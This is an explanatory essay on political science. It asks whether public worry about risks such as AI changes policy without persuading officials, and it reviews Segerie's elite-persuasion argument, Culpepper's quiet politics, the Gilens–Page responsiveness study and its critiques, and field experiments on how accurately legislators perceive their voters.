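# Does public concern about a risk change policy when decision-makers are not convinced?

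## The argument and what would count as a test of it

Political scientists use "responsiveness" to mean how far policy moves in the direction that public opinion favours. It is often low on risks from industry and new technology. Large majorities tell pollsters that a danger worries them, and governments carry on much as before. Some people who campaign on the risks of artificial intelligence explain this by arguing that public worry achieves little until the officials, advisers and legislators who shape policy believe in the danger themselves. They usually cite climate change as a comparison.

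The United States in the autumn of 2026 shows the pattern they have in mind. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control. Less than two weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Policy did change somewhat. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models, which the administration ran under an unpublished framework. But by early December, Congress had still not acted on the serious bills on advanced AI.

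### Concern, salience and belief

Public concern means the share of people who say, when asked, that a risk worries them or that they want the government to act on it. The 64% measures public concern. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about and vote on without prompting, and it can stay near zero while concern is high. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) gives AI as an example. The share of people telling the pollster YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Yet AI was missing from the 24 national problems that the Pew Research Center asked about in February 2025, and only about 1% named it when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Segerie thought salience was still low by mid-2026 but climbing fast. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event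 that puts a risk on the agenda of the public and officials at the same time. It can raise salience within days, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did for nuclear safety.

The policy elite are the officials, legislators, senior staff, advisers and prominent commentators who set, draft, enforce or interpret policy. Membership depends on role rather than wealth, so a committee aide on an ordinary salary who drafts a clause belongs to it. Voters sometimes take their opinion from a signal given by a party leader or another trusted figure, which is called an elite cue. Trump's "hoax" post was an elite cue to Republicans, though 54% of them told pollsters soon afterwards that AI was moving too fast.

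Persuasion happens when a decision-maker comes to believe that the risk is real and serious. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, acted as a persuaded legislator would when he sponsored a bill for government testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control, while a president of his own party opposed new restrictions. Compliance without persuasion happens when a decision-maker acts on a risk they don't believe in because they would lose votes, money or office if they refused. Johnson would be complying without persuasion if he still thought the warnings were overstated but brought a strict AI bill to a vote because Republican members feared for their seats.

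Belief does not guarantee action either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump opposed slowing AI down for fear that China would gain an advantage. Someone fully convinced of the danger could have the same fear. The campaigners' argument is about whether elite belief is needed, so it can be right even if belief alone is not enough.

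### The premises

The argument starts from the fact that officials don't have to act on polls. If few people base their vote on an issue, an official who ignores a poll about it will lose few votes.

Officials also have discretion at many stages. Some of these are veto points, where one person or body can stop a policy. A committee chair can decline to take up a bill, and party leaders can keep it from reaching the floor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by September, none of which had reached the full House. Officials still have discretion after a law passes, because they decide whom to investigate and whom to fine. Segerie points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that has rarely been strongly enforced, and thinks the same could happen with the EU's AI Act.

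While they exercise this discretion, officials hear mostly from organised interests: firms, trade bodies, unions and campaign groups with the staff and money to lobby continuously. Segerie's best figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying. Senior people at the European Commission held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics. These meetings are evidence of industry's access but not of its influence, and the EU still adopted its AI Act the following year.

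The next premise is that officials who think a risk is imaginary will use their discretion to delay measures against it, dilute them, or leave them unenforced. They may do this in good faith, as when a regulator with too few staff assigns them to where the harm seems to be. Segerie adds that a recommendation adopted without its reasons is fragile, because the people who have to carry it out cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient. The campaigners conclude that somebody must convince the elite.

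The argument's weak step is from the claim that polls don't bind officials to the claim that the public doesn't. Elections, referendums and lawsuits can all force officials to act, and it is harder for officials to stall when people are watching them. The argument shows that elite belief is necessary only if outside pressure is never strong enough, or never lasts long enough, to control decision-makers who disagree with its aim.

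The argument has two versions. In the strong version, public concern produces no real change in policy unless the elite is persuaded. In the weak version, public concern has much less effect unless the elite is persuaded. When the public is concerned, real change has probability *a* if the elite is persuaded and *b* if it is not. In the strong version, *b* is zero or negligibly above it, while in the weak version *b* is well below *a*. One clear case of real change without elite persuasion is enough to refute the claim that *b* is zero. Testing the weak version requires comparing rates across many decisions, which a handful of chosen cases does not allow.

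### Two funnels

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, makes the fullest recent case for persuading the elite in a post. He argues that good AI safety practices already exist, but that companies and governments are not applying them because political will is missing. He describes political will in a single policymaker as a ladder. At level 0, the policymaker is aware that serious people see a big problem. At level 1, the policymaker is convinced of the problem, at level 2 engaged in pushing for safety, and at level 3 a champion who pushes even alone or at some personal risk. Overall political will, in his account, depends on where everyone who sets, enforces or narrates policy stands on this ladder.

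Segerie's target is roughly 100 to 1,000 people. About 100 of them set the direction, and the rest are the staff, cabinet advisers, think-tank researchers and leading journalists around them. He targets this group rather than just the president because campaigners cannot reach Trump directly, and because a president's opinions are roughly an average of what the advisers think. The effect of a law also depends on how well the office responsible enforces it.

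He estimates that most of this layer have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. At least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached level 0. The US Congress was further along. Forty members, or 7%, had spoken publicly about human-level AI or loss of control, and the number was doubling every five and a half months. He counted about three champions. Apart from the count of members, these are his own impressions, and his organisation does this kind of work, as he points out.

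He also admits that persuasion is hard. He cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. He proposes that several people, independent of one another, make the case repeatedly. That may be right, but it makes the elite route slow, and a strategy that depends on it has to allow for the time.

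Segerie calls the ladder the belief funnel. He also describes a public incentive funnel, which makes inaction "politically costly through public salience". He writes that both matter, but adds, "I won't adjudicate between them here". He concentrates on the belief funnel because campaigners have barely started on it, and he judges that additional work would do the most good there. He therefore does not hold the strong version, which is a reconstruction of what someone would have to defend to claim that a worried public cannot move an unconvinced government.

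His definition of political will obscures part of the question. If will consists of belief, a parliament of sceptics that passes a strict law because its members fear losing their seats has no political will. He relaxes the definition himself when he discusses enforcement, where he thinks it entirely plausible that the AI Act will produce no meaningful penalties "without greater political salience".

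A reader objected that the funnels are not independent. Politicians want to be re-elected and unelected staff answer to them, so public pressure is one of the main things that makes either group take a problem seriously. Segerie replied that the link is loose and slow, and that the two funnels are separable "at first order". He cited a French video on superintelligence that his organisation, CeSIA, had helped to bring about. It drew five million views and some talk inside the administration, but CeSIA's concrete wins followed face-to-face conversations. He added that Americans had favoured regulation for some time while Washington had largely not acted, and that state laws on AI had come from individual legislators who cared a great deal, such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York.

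This evidence does not settle the question. The American polls measure concern at a time when the issue has low salience, and nobody expects the public to have much influence under those conditions. Wiener and Bores each needed a majority of their colleagues and a governor's signature to enact their bills, and Segerie does not describe what those legislators and governors believed. He also grants that public attention might at some point pass a threshold and grow rapidly.

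Another reader, a professional lobbyist on AI policy, thought that persuading elites was the harder route. The reader wrote that American policymakers want votes and money, and that trying to change their beliefs is difficult if neither voters nor donors want the policy, especially once the issue has moved from staff into electoral politics.

### Why business wins when few people are watching

The best-developed theory of when public opinion matters comes from a study of company law. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Those rules decide whether an outsider can buy a company against its managers' wishes, so managers care about them intensely and hardly any voters do. The four countries ended up with very different rules, and Culpepper found that neither the party in power nor the alignment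 of interest groups explained the differences. In each country, the managers of large firms got the rules they favoured.

In Culpepper's account, the managers won through strong lobbying and the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise, not by giving money to campaigns. The government often handed the drafting to a committee of experts. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes the Peters Committee, which met in the Netherlands in 1997 to write a voluntary code of good corporate practice. A former chief executive chaired it, and the association of Dutch share-issuing companies had a seat, but the unions did not. Dutch companies largely ignored its forty recommendations, and the managers kept their defences against takeover. The code is a good example of a symbolic response, an official act that acknowledges public concern without changing what is done about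 the risk.

Culpepper calls this quiet politics, and it stops working when the public starts to pay attention. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the conflicts of interest of accounting firms turned from a technical matter into a public one, which gave politicians a reason to take up the issue and journalists a reason to learn the details. Culpepper concludes in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Mark Smith found something similar, according to a summary in American Affairs. Across more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

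When salience is low, Culpepper's evidence supports nearly every premise of the campaigners' argument: officials have discretion, they defer to the industry's experts, and vague public disapproval leads to a voluntary code. When salience is high, politicians change course, and nothing in the account requires them to have changed their minds about the substance. If AI and climate policy work the way company law does, the strong version of the argument holds only when salience is low. It is unclear whether they do, because managers and reformers disagreed about who should control a company, not about whether a danger existed. Officials may find it easier to give way on a question of fairness than on a catastrophe they think is imaginary.

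Salience can also change. Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen, introducing a set of later studies in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, describe it as something people construct, not a fixed property of a subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) base a rival strategy on this idea in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They agree with Segerie that elites and institutions decide policy while an issue has low salience, and conclude that campaigners should raise the salience of AI until voters demand rules.

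### Four routes from opinion to a decision

Public opinion can influence a decision in at least four ways. The most familiar is through politicians' fear of losing votes. This works only if the risk is salient enough for voters to remember it on polling day, and it affects regulators only through the politicians above them.

Public opinion can also change the agenda by getting a subject into hearings, bills and party programmes that would otherwise have left it out. Whoever schedules votes can still keep the subject from reaching one, as with the eleven House bills.

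Politicians' beliefs about what voters want are a separate route to policy change, because those beliefs can be wrong. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention, and that this depends heavily on the press. An official may overlook a majority or give in to one that does not exist. Correcting such a mistake could change an official's vote without changing anyone's view of the risk.

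People can also bypass politicians or compel them to act through direct instruments such as referendums, court cases and boycotts. Swiss voters approved popular initiatives on executive pay and immigration despite united opposition from business. But they rejected one on inheritance tax after business associations argued that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms, so a public vote does not guarantee that business loses. Officials usually write the rules that carry out a referendum, and they regain discretion at that point. A boycott can succeed without any action by officials if the company gives way.

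None of the four requires officials to believe in the risk. Defending the strong version means arguing that all four fail in practice or produce only gestures.

### The test

For any episode one can ask whether the public was concerned and whether the deciders were persuaded, which gives four combinations.

| | Deciders persuaded | Deciders not persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Public concerned** | Real change is likely, but it is hard to tell which of the two produced it | On the strong version, no real change. Real change here refutes it |
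| **Public not concerned** | Real change here means that elite belief can do without the public | Neither version gives a reason to expect change |

The top right cell is the decisive test of the strong version. Researchers have to record salience as well as concern, because on Culpepper's account results in that cell should differ between quiet and noisy issues.

Effects on policy fall into four grades, and only the top two, law and enforcement, count as "real change". The lowest grade is agenda, which means that officials take the matter up. In December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress, which is an effect of this grade. The second grade is a symbolic response, such as the Dutch code. The third, law, covers any binding decision, whether a statute, a regulation, a treaty or the cancellation of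 a programme. The fourth, enforcement, means that officials apply the decision and somebody behaves differently as a result. If unconvinced legislators pass a law and unconvinced regulators ignore it, that would refute the strong version as a claim about legislation but support it as a claim about enforcement.

The grades need not occur in order, and some acts are hard to classify. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it. The accord is not binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays news that the two sides have since agreed on deadlines, including the end of December for hiring external safety auditors.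 The accord will have been symbolic if the companies miss that deadline and nothing follows, but if they meet it, their conduct will have changed without a law.

Belief is the hardest thing to establish. One reader of Segerie's post proposed a ladder of eight rungs instead of four, with separate rungs for agreeing in private and saying so on the record, and Segerie accepted the proposal. The distinction matters because some officials believe in a risk but keep quiet, while others give in to pressure and later claim they believed all along. What officials said or wrote before the pressure began and what they did after it ended are both better evidence than any later explanation.

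The test also depends on whose beliefs we count. Nearly every law has at least one sincere sponsor, so if one were enough to save the strong version, almost nothing could refute it. We should look instead at the people who could have stopped the measure and did not. If they were unconvinced but the sponsor was convinced, we can conclude at most that the measure needed a convinced sponsor, which is a much weaker requirement than convincing several hundred people.

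Finally, the public and elites can influence each other, or the same event can influence both. If public concern rose only after party leaders had issued warnings, it was partly a response to them and cannot count as an independent cause. A focusing event may also convince officials and frighten voters in the same week. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Segerie found that this helped in his meetings with ministers' staff, but only on the subject of cyberattacks, and some of them asked whether it was just hype. Because public and elite views can be linked in these ways, a single episode can refute the strong version only if the decision-makers' disbelief is well documented. For the weak version, the natural starting point is a large sample of decisions, such as the one Martin Gilens and Benjamin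 Page assembled for the United States.

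## How often US policy follows ordinary citizens: a study of 1,779 policy questions

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 proposals and concluded that average Americans have little or no independent influence on what their government does. Several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not conclude this. If their result holds, a worried public gets what it wants only when more powerful people want it too, which would help the campaigners' case. Other political scientists have disputed the result ever since.

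### How Gilens and Page measured opinion and policy

Gilens and his assistants searched national surveys from 1981 to 2002 for questions asking whether people favoured or opposed a change in policy. A question qualified if it allowed two answers, named a specific policy, concerned something the federal government could decide and attached no conditions. This left 1,923 questions. They then dropped questions where the change needed a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court ruling, where they had no breakdown of answers by income, or where policy had changed only partly. The remaining 1,779 included a 1989 question about increasing the defence budget and a 1993 question about building a fence along the whole Mexican border.

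A proposal counted as adopted if the change happened within four years of the survey. The assistants checked this in news reports, government data and academic papers, and found that most of the changes came within two years. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) reports that 588 of the proposals, or 33%, were adopted. A rule that took five years to write would count as not adopted, which matters for risks that governments regulate slowly.

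The surveys grouped incomes in different ways, so for each question Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate the opinions of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In the 2014 article, the 50th percentile represents the average citizen and the 90th represents what Gilens and Page call economic elites. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012. These people are affluent but not rich, and they are not the policy elite in the campaigners' argument. Gilens and Page defend the measure with a 2011 survey that included only 76 people from the top 2% of earners. The views of this group correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent.

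To measure the positions of organised interests, Gilens started from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies in Washington and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Coders recorded whether each group was strongly or somewhat for or against each proposal, and a "somewhat" position counted half as much as a strong one. The index of group alignment is ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1), where *F* is the weighted total in favour and *O* the weighted total against. The logarithms make each extra group on a side count for less than the one before. Five strong opponents and no supporters give a score of −1.8, and doubling the opponents to ten lowers it only to −2.4.

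### What the regression found

A regression estimates how much one group's support raises a proposal's chances when the support of the other groups stays the same. This is difficult when the groups mostly agree.

Suppose Congress considers 100 proposals. The middle class and the affluent both favour 45 of them and both oppose another 45. Of the remaining ten, the middle class alone favours five and the affluent alone favour the other five. Congress always does what the affluent want. It still passes 45 of the 50 proposals that the middle class favours and only five of the 50 that it opposes, so middle-class support seems to raise a proposal's chances by 80 percentage points. A regression that includes both groups measures the effect of middle-class support among proposals on which the affluent take the same side. Middle-class support makes no difference to whether those proposals pass, so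 its coefficient is 0, while the coefficient for affluent support is 1.

That answer comes entirely from the ten disputed proposals. If the middle class had won two of them, one by getting a change and one by blocking a change, the coefficients would be 0.8 and 0.2. Gilens and Page used degrees of support, which carry more information than simple majorities, but their estimates also depend on the limited differences between the two groups.

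Their main results are these:

| | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| **Average citizens** | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| **Affluent citizens** | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| **Interest groups** | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The 0.03 coefficient has a standard error of 0.08, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Gilens and Page also used the coefficients to predict how often proposals would be adopted as one group's position changed and the others stayed neutral. A proposal has about a 30% chance of adoption whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens favours it. The chance rises from 18% when one in five affluent citizens favour it to 45% when four in five do. It is 16% when five interest groups are strongly opposed and none are in favour, and 47% when interest groups are strongly in favour.

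Business groups had a coefficient of 0.43, compared with 0.24 for mass-membership groups such as unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP. But about twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute. When Gilens and Page adjusted for this difference, a single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group. On these figures, campaign groups have less influence because they have fewer allies, rather than because officials ignore groups of their kind.

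In Gilens and Page's raw data, a policy change happened about 30% of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it, and about 43% of the time when 80% did. They attribute these low rates to the many veto points in the American system, including two chambers of Congress, the separation of powers and the rules of procedure. The affluent face the same obstacles. In Bashir's reanalysis, changes that at least 80% of the affluent favoured happened 52% of the time, compared with 47% for changes with the same support among median-income Americans.

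### Whether the two income groups are too alike to separate

The measured preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans correlate at 0.94, so similar that an ordinary regression gave implausible results. Gilens and Page reasoned that part of this similarity came from survey flaws that affected both groups' answers. They compared 116 sets of similar questions from the same year and estimated that this shared error produced 17% of the covariance between the two groups. Removing it lowered the correlation to 0.78.

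The near-zero coefficient depends heavily on that figure. A rough calculation can leave out the interest groups, whose positions hardly correlate with those of either income group, and assume that opinion varies equally in both income groups. The coefficient for average citizens is then (0.64 − 0.81*r*) / (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the two income groups. When *r* is 0.78, the coefficient is 0.02, close to the published 0.03. It would be 0.14 if *r* were 0.70, and −0.17 if *r* were 0.85, as if Congress became less likely to act the more average citizens wanted it to. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that Gilens and Page almost certainly overestimated the shared error and that nobody can know its true size. If so, the regression establishes neither that average citizens have no influence nor that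 they have much.

Bashir tried to show the same weakness by simulation. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. When he ran the regression on these data, it estimated the coefficient for average citizens as near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and objected that Bashir had kept only the artificial datasets in which each group's separate coefficient was close to the real one, about 5% of the total. The separate coefficients largely determine the joint ones, as the calculation above shows, so this selection favoured results near zero. Bashir had also reduced a continuous outcome to yes or no in a way that shrank the coefficients. Without these two steps, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave a result near zero. Gilens's argument is the stronger one, though it does not remove the uncertainty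 about shared error.

Bashir's objection that the model fits poorly is harder to answer. The three predictors together explain only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page attribute this low figure partly to crude measures, and a weak fit does not make a coefficient wrong. But a model that explains so little is weak evidence that anyone dominates policy. Even when neither the affluent nor the average citizen favoured a change, it happened 23% of the time. Officials' own beliefs could account for some of the unexplained variation.

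### Who wins when the middle class and the affluent disagree

Majorities of the affluent and the middle class took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 10%. Bashir found that the middle class got its way in 47% of these disputes. He also found that when one income group was opposed by both the other group and the interest groups, the affluent won 32% of the time and the middle class 30%. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win*, suggest that income may not matter very much, and that other divisions among voters, or other actors, may be more relevant to policy.

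However, a side can win a dispute without having influenced the outcome. Two-thirds of all proposals fail, and the middle class more often opposed change in these disputes. A group with no influence would win more than half of its disputes if it usually opposed change. The 47% figure is therefore consistent with the affluent having more influence, but not with the near-total control that some commentators inferred.

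Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argues that politicians who follow one group can also give another group what it wants, if both groups rank proposals in the same order. Suppose 72% of the middle class want more money for schools and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while the figures for the affluent are 60% and 40%. The groups differ by 12 points on both proposals, but school funding has more support in each group. A politician with time for only one proposal would choose schools, whichever group he or she followed. Enns calls this coincidental representation.

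Middle-class and affluent Americans often have similar policy preferences. In Gilens's data, their levels of support were within ten percentage points of each other on 82% of the questions, and still correlated at 0.68 on the rest. For those remaining questions, Enns recalculated the predicted policy outcomes as if the middle class had all the influence that Gilens attributed to the affluent, and the affluent had none. About two-thirds of the new predictions fell within the margin of error of the original ones.

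The same method gave a very different result for political parties. On questions from 1999 to 2002, the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans correlated at only 0.43, and policy followed the Republicans, whose party controlled at least part of Congress throughout. Enns estimates that policy would have looked very different if it had followed strong Democrats instead. A national average can therefore hide the disagreement that matters most to politicians, who need to keep their own party's voters.

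Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answered that he had always accepted that income groups often agree, but that his concern was influence. He argued that people who get what they want only because others also want it have no control over what happens when the others change their minds. He added that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison rested on 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

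Enns and Gilens can both be right, because Enns is describing who gets the policies they want and Gilens is describing who controls policy. The campaigners' argument is about control. On the many proposals where the two income groups agreed, the outcomes alone cannot show who controlled the decision.

### The 2026 challenge

Before he worked with Page, Gilens had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He studied only proposals on which support differed between income groups by more than ten percentage points. There were 723 such proposals when he compared the poorest with the affluent. Their adoption was clearly related to support among the affluent (a coefficient of 0.46) but almost unrelated to support among the poorest (0.02).

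Enns argued in 2026 that this selection creates an illusion known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined. The 723 proposals can be divided into those the affluent liked more than the poor did and those the poor liked more. Within each group, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. But the proposals the affluent liked more passed more often overall, and support for them among the poor was lower because of how the group was chosen. When the groups are combined, many proposals with little support from the poor pass and many with a lot of support fail, so adoption no longer rises with support among the poor.

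To check this, Enns simulated a country in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence and applied Gilens's method. The resulting coefficients were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as those Gilens had published. When Enns allowed for the difference between the two piles in the real data, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31. He also noted that the same method makes policy appear unresponsive to women, Democrats and independents, which is hard to believe of elected politicians.

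He shows that even his corrected method gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31 in a simulated country where policy ignored them completely, because their views resemble those of the affluent so closely. He concludes that no one can use these data to tell which income group policy follows.

Enns compared the preferences of the public as a whole with the positions of interest groups and found that both predicted policy to a similar extent, with coefficients of 2.95 and 2.66 respectively, on a different scale from Gilens and Page's. Public opinion therefore still predicted policy after allowing for organised lobbying. This does not rule out the possibility that policy followed the affluent and matched the public's preferences by coincidence, since the two groups' preferences correlate at 0.95.

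The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this changed the political picture much. In Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, he accepted the point about method but noted that proposals the affluent preferred still passed more often, which sounded close to what people had already taken from Gilens. Enns replied with a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, which 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported. Since 83% of the affluent opposed the cut, a better chance of adoption would hardly have been a privilege for them. Enns suspects that billionaires, large companies or politicians' own preferences may explain the pattern, but the surveys measure none of these.

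### Evidence that policy does follow the public

In 1983 Page and Robert Shapiro published one of the best-known studies on the other side. They found that when public opinion shifted, policy moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Alan Monroe found that federal policy agreed with the majority about as often. Gilens and Page think these findings may be largely spurious, because neither study accounted for the preferences of the affluent or of interest groups. They also concede that leaders and interest groups try to shape public opinion, so some of the agreement may come from their influence on the public.

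Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared how California's legislators voted on 77 issues with how residents of the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer people were less well represented. Enns cites several researchers, including Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard, for the view that where inequality does appear, it varies with the issue and the party in power. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell's comparison, which covers a wider set of countries, is titled *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*.

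Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat to explain how policy and opinion affect each other over time. People have a preferred level of policy, *P\**, and compare it with the current level, *P*. When a survey asks whether the government is doing too little or too much, the answers reflect the difference, *R* = *P\** − *P*. If politicians are responsive, policy changes each year by roughly *kR*, where *k* measures how responsive they are. As *P* rises toward *P\**, *R* shrinks until the public stops asking for more.

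For example, if the strictness of chemical regulation is two out of ten and the public wants six, *R* is four. If *k* is 0.5, the legislature raises strictness by two points in the first year and one in the second, which brings it to five and reduces *R* to one. A pollster would report that demand for more regulation had fallen sharply, even though the public still wanted six.

Falling demand for action can therefore mean that the government has acted. If demand stays high for years while policy does not change, *k* is close to zero on that issue. The mechanism also requires people to notice what the government is doing, which is more likely when an issue is salient. The model has no term for politicians' own beliefs. Legislators who think the chemicals are harmless but fear the voters could produce the same *k* of 0.5 as legislators who are convinced of the danger.

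### Salience and elections

Gilens and Page say the proposals they studied tend to be fairly salient, since pollsters thought them worth asking about. They reason that if the public has no influence on these, it is unlikely to have much on obscure ones. But a pollster's interest is a weak sign of salience, as the many polls on AI show, and the regression does not separate high-salience issues from low-salience ones.

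Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. In a 2003 review of published research, Paul Burstein concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy and that salience increases it. Gilens's data also support this. *Congress Really, Truly Doesn't Care About the Middle Class* (Mother Jones, 2012) describes his finding that middle-income Americans have moderate influence in election years, though less than the affluent, while in other years Congress responds only to the well-off. Officials' beliefs about policy are unlikely to shift back and forth with the electoral calendar, so fear of losing votes is the more natural explanation. This comparison still relies on separating income groups, so the problems Enns describes may affect it too.

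### Income and belief

None of this research tests the campaigners' argument directly, because it groups people by income rather than by their role in making policy. Gilens and Page write that their data cannot address theories about public officials or party activists, many of whom are not highly paid.

Even if the affluent do have more influence, there are several possible reasons. They donate, vote and volunteer more. They may also resemble officials in education and social circle, so policy would match affluent opinion whenever officials acted on their own views. That would fit the campaigners' view that policy follows what officials believe, but it would look the same in the regression as a Congress that obeyed its donors. Gelman also suggests that the gap between Republican and Democratic states may follow the views of their richer voters more closely than those of their poorer voters.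 Politicians' positions could then match affluent opinion without anyone responding to it.

A 2005 study of foreign policy by Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page comes closer to testing whether public concern moves unconvinced officials. They compared the preferences of government officials with those of the public, business leaders, labour leaders and experts. Once they allowed for the influence of business leaders and other elites, the public appeared to have little or no influence on officials' preferences. Because the study measures influence on officials' views, it does not establish what officials do when they remain unpersuaded and voters are angry. Voters are also seldom angry about foreign policy.

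The surveys measured support for policies rather than worry about risks. Someone can fear a nuclear accident but oppose every measure a pollster describes, or support a safety rule without worrying much. Comparing income groups also explains little about environmental policy. In The Monkey Cage's *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), Gilens wrote that preferences differed little by income on about half of the proposals in his data, including most of those on the environment. If rich and middle-income people want the same environmental protections and do not get them, the preferences of the affluent cannot be the obstacle.

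Broad support in a poll is a poor guide to what the government will do within four years. Even a proposal that 80% of people favour fails more often than it succeeds. That fits the weak version of the argument, but it fits just as well if most members of Congress were convinced and veto points still blocked the proposals. Many popular proposals did become law, but nobody recorded how many of the people who could have stopped them were unconvinced, so the data can't test the strong version. To find out whether public concern sways unconvinced officials, researchers would have to record officials' beliefs before they decide, or change what legislators know about their voters and see whether the legislators vote differently.

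## What legislators do when told what voters want: field experiments

American politicians often misjudge what their voters want. To test whether better information changes how legislators vote, researchers have given poll results to randomly chosen legislators, or arranged for constituents to call them, and compared their votes with those of legislators who weren't contacted. Choosing at random avoids the main difficulty with Gilens and Page's data, where nobody could separate influence from coincidence.

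### How wrong officials are about their voters

Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014, mainly state legislators and candidates for state legislatures. They asked politicians what share of people in their district held a given view, across nine issues in all, and compared the answers with estimates from a large national survey. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. On gun control the error was more than 20 percentage points. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one.

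The politicians did know roughly how their districts compared with others. Suppose support for a measure is 40% in one district and 60% in another, and the two politicians guess 20% and 40%. They rank the districts correctly, but the second politician wrongly thinks most constituents oppose the measure. Errors of this kind persisted even in very competitive districts, where politicians have the most reason to judge opinion accurately.

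Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians make these errors because of who contacts them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. In earlier periods, when the two sides took part more equally, politicians did not seem to make the same mistake. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. If it is right, the errors could shrink or reverse when Democrats mobilise. The figures on politicians' errors are from 2012 and 2014 and may not hold today.

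Congressional staff make similar mistakes. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the kind of people Segerie wants campaigners to persuade, for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018). Over 80% said constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. Yet 78% underestimated their constituents' support for limits on carbon dioxide, and 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Actual support for the carbon limits ranged from 50% to 82% across districts, while staffers' guesses ranged from 0% to 100%.

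Long service in Congress did not improve the estimates, and a close election made little difference. Republican staff who expected their member to win by only two points were still wrong about background checks by about 43 points. Only 9.6% of invited staff took the survey, and Democratic offices were over-represented, but the sample otherwise looked much like Congress.

Staff who supported a policy estimated public support for it to be 17 to 36 points higher than staff who opposed it did, depending on the issue. An interview in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* calls this pattern a false consensus effect, in which elites believe that the public agrees with them. The effect appeared regardless of how insular the elites' sources of information were. This helps the campaigners' argument, because an official who thinks a risk is imaginary will probably underestimate how many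 voters worry about it, and so will feel less pressure than there is. The pattern could also arise because staff adopt the opinions they think their constituents hold.

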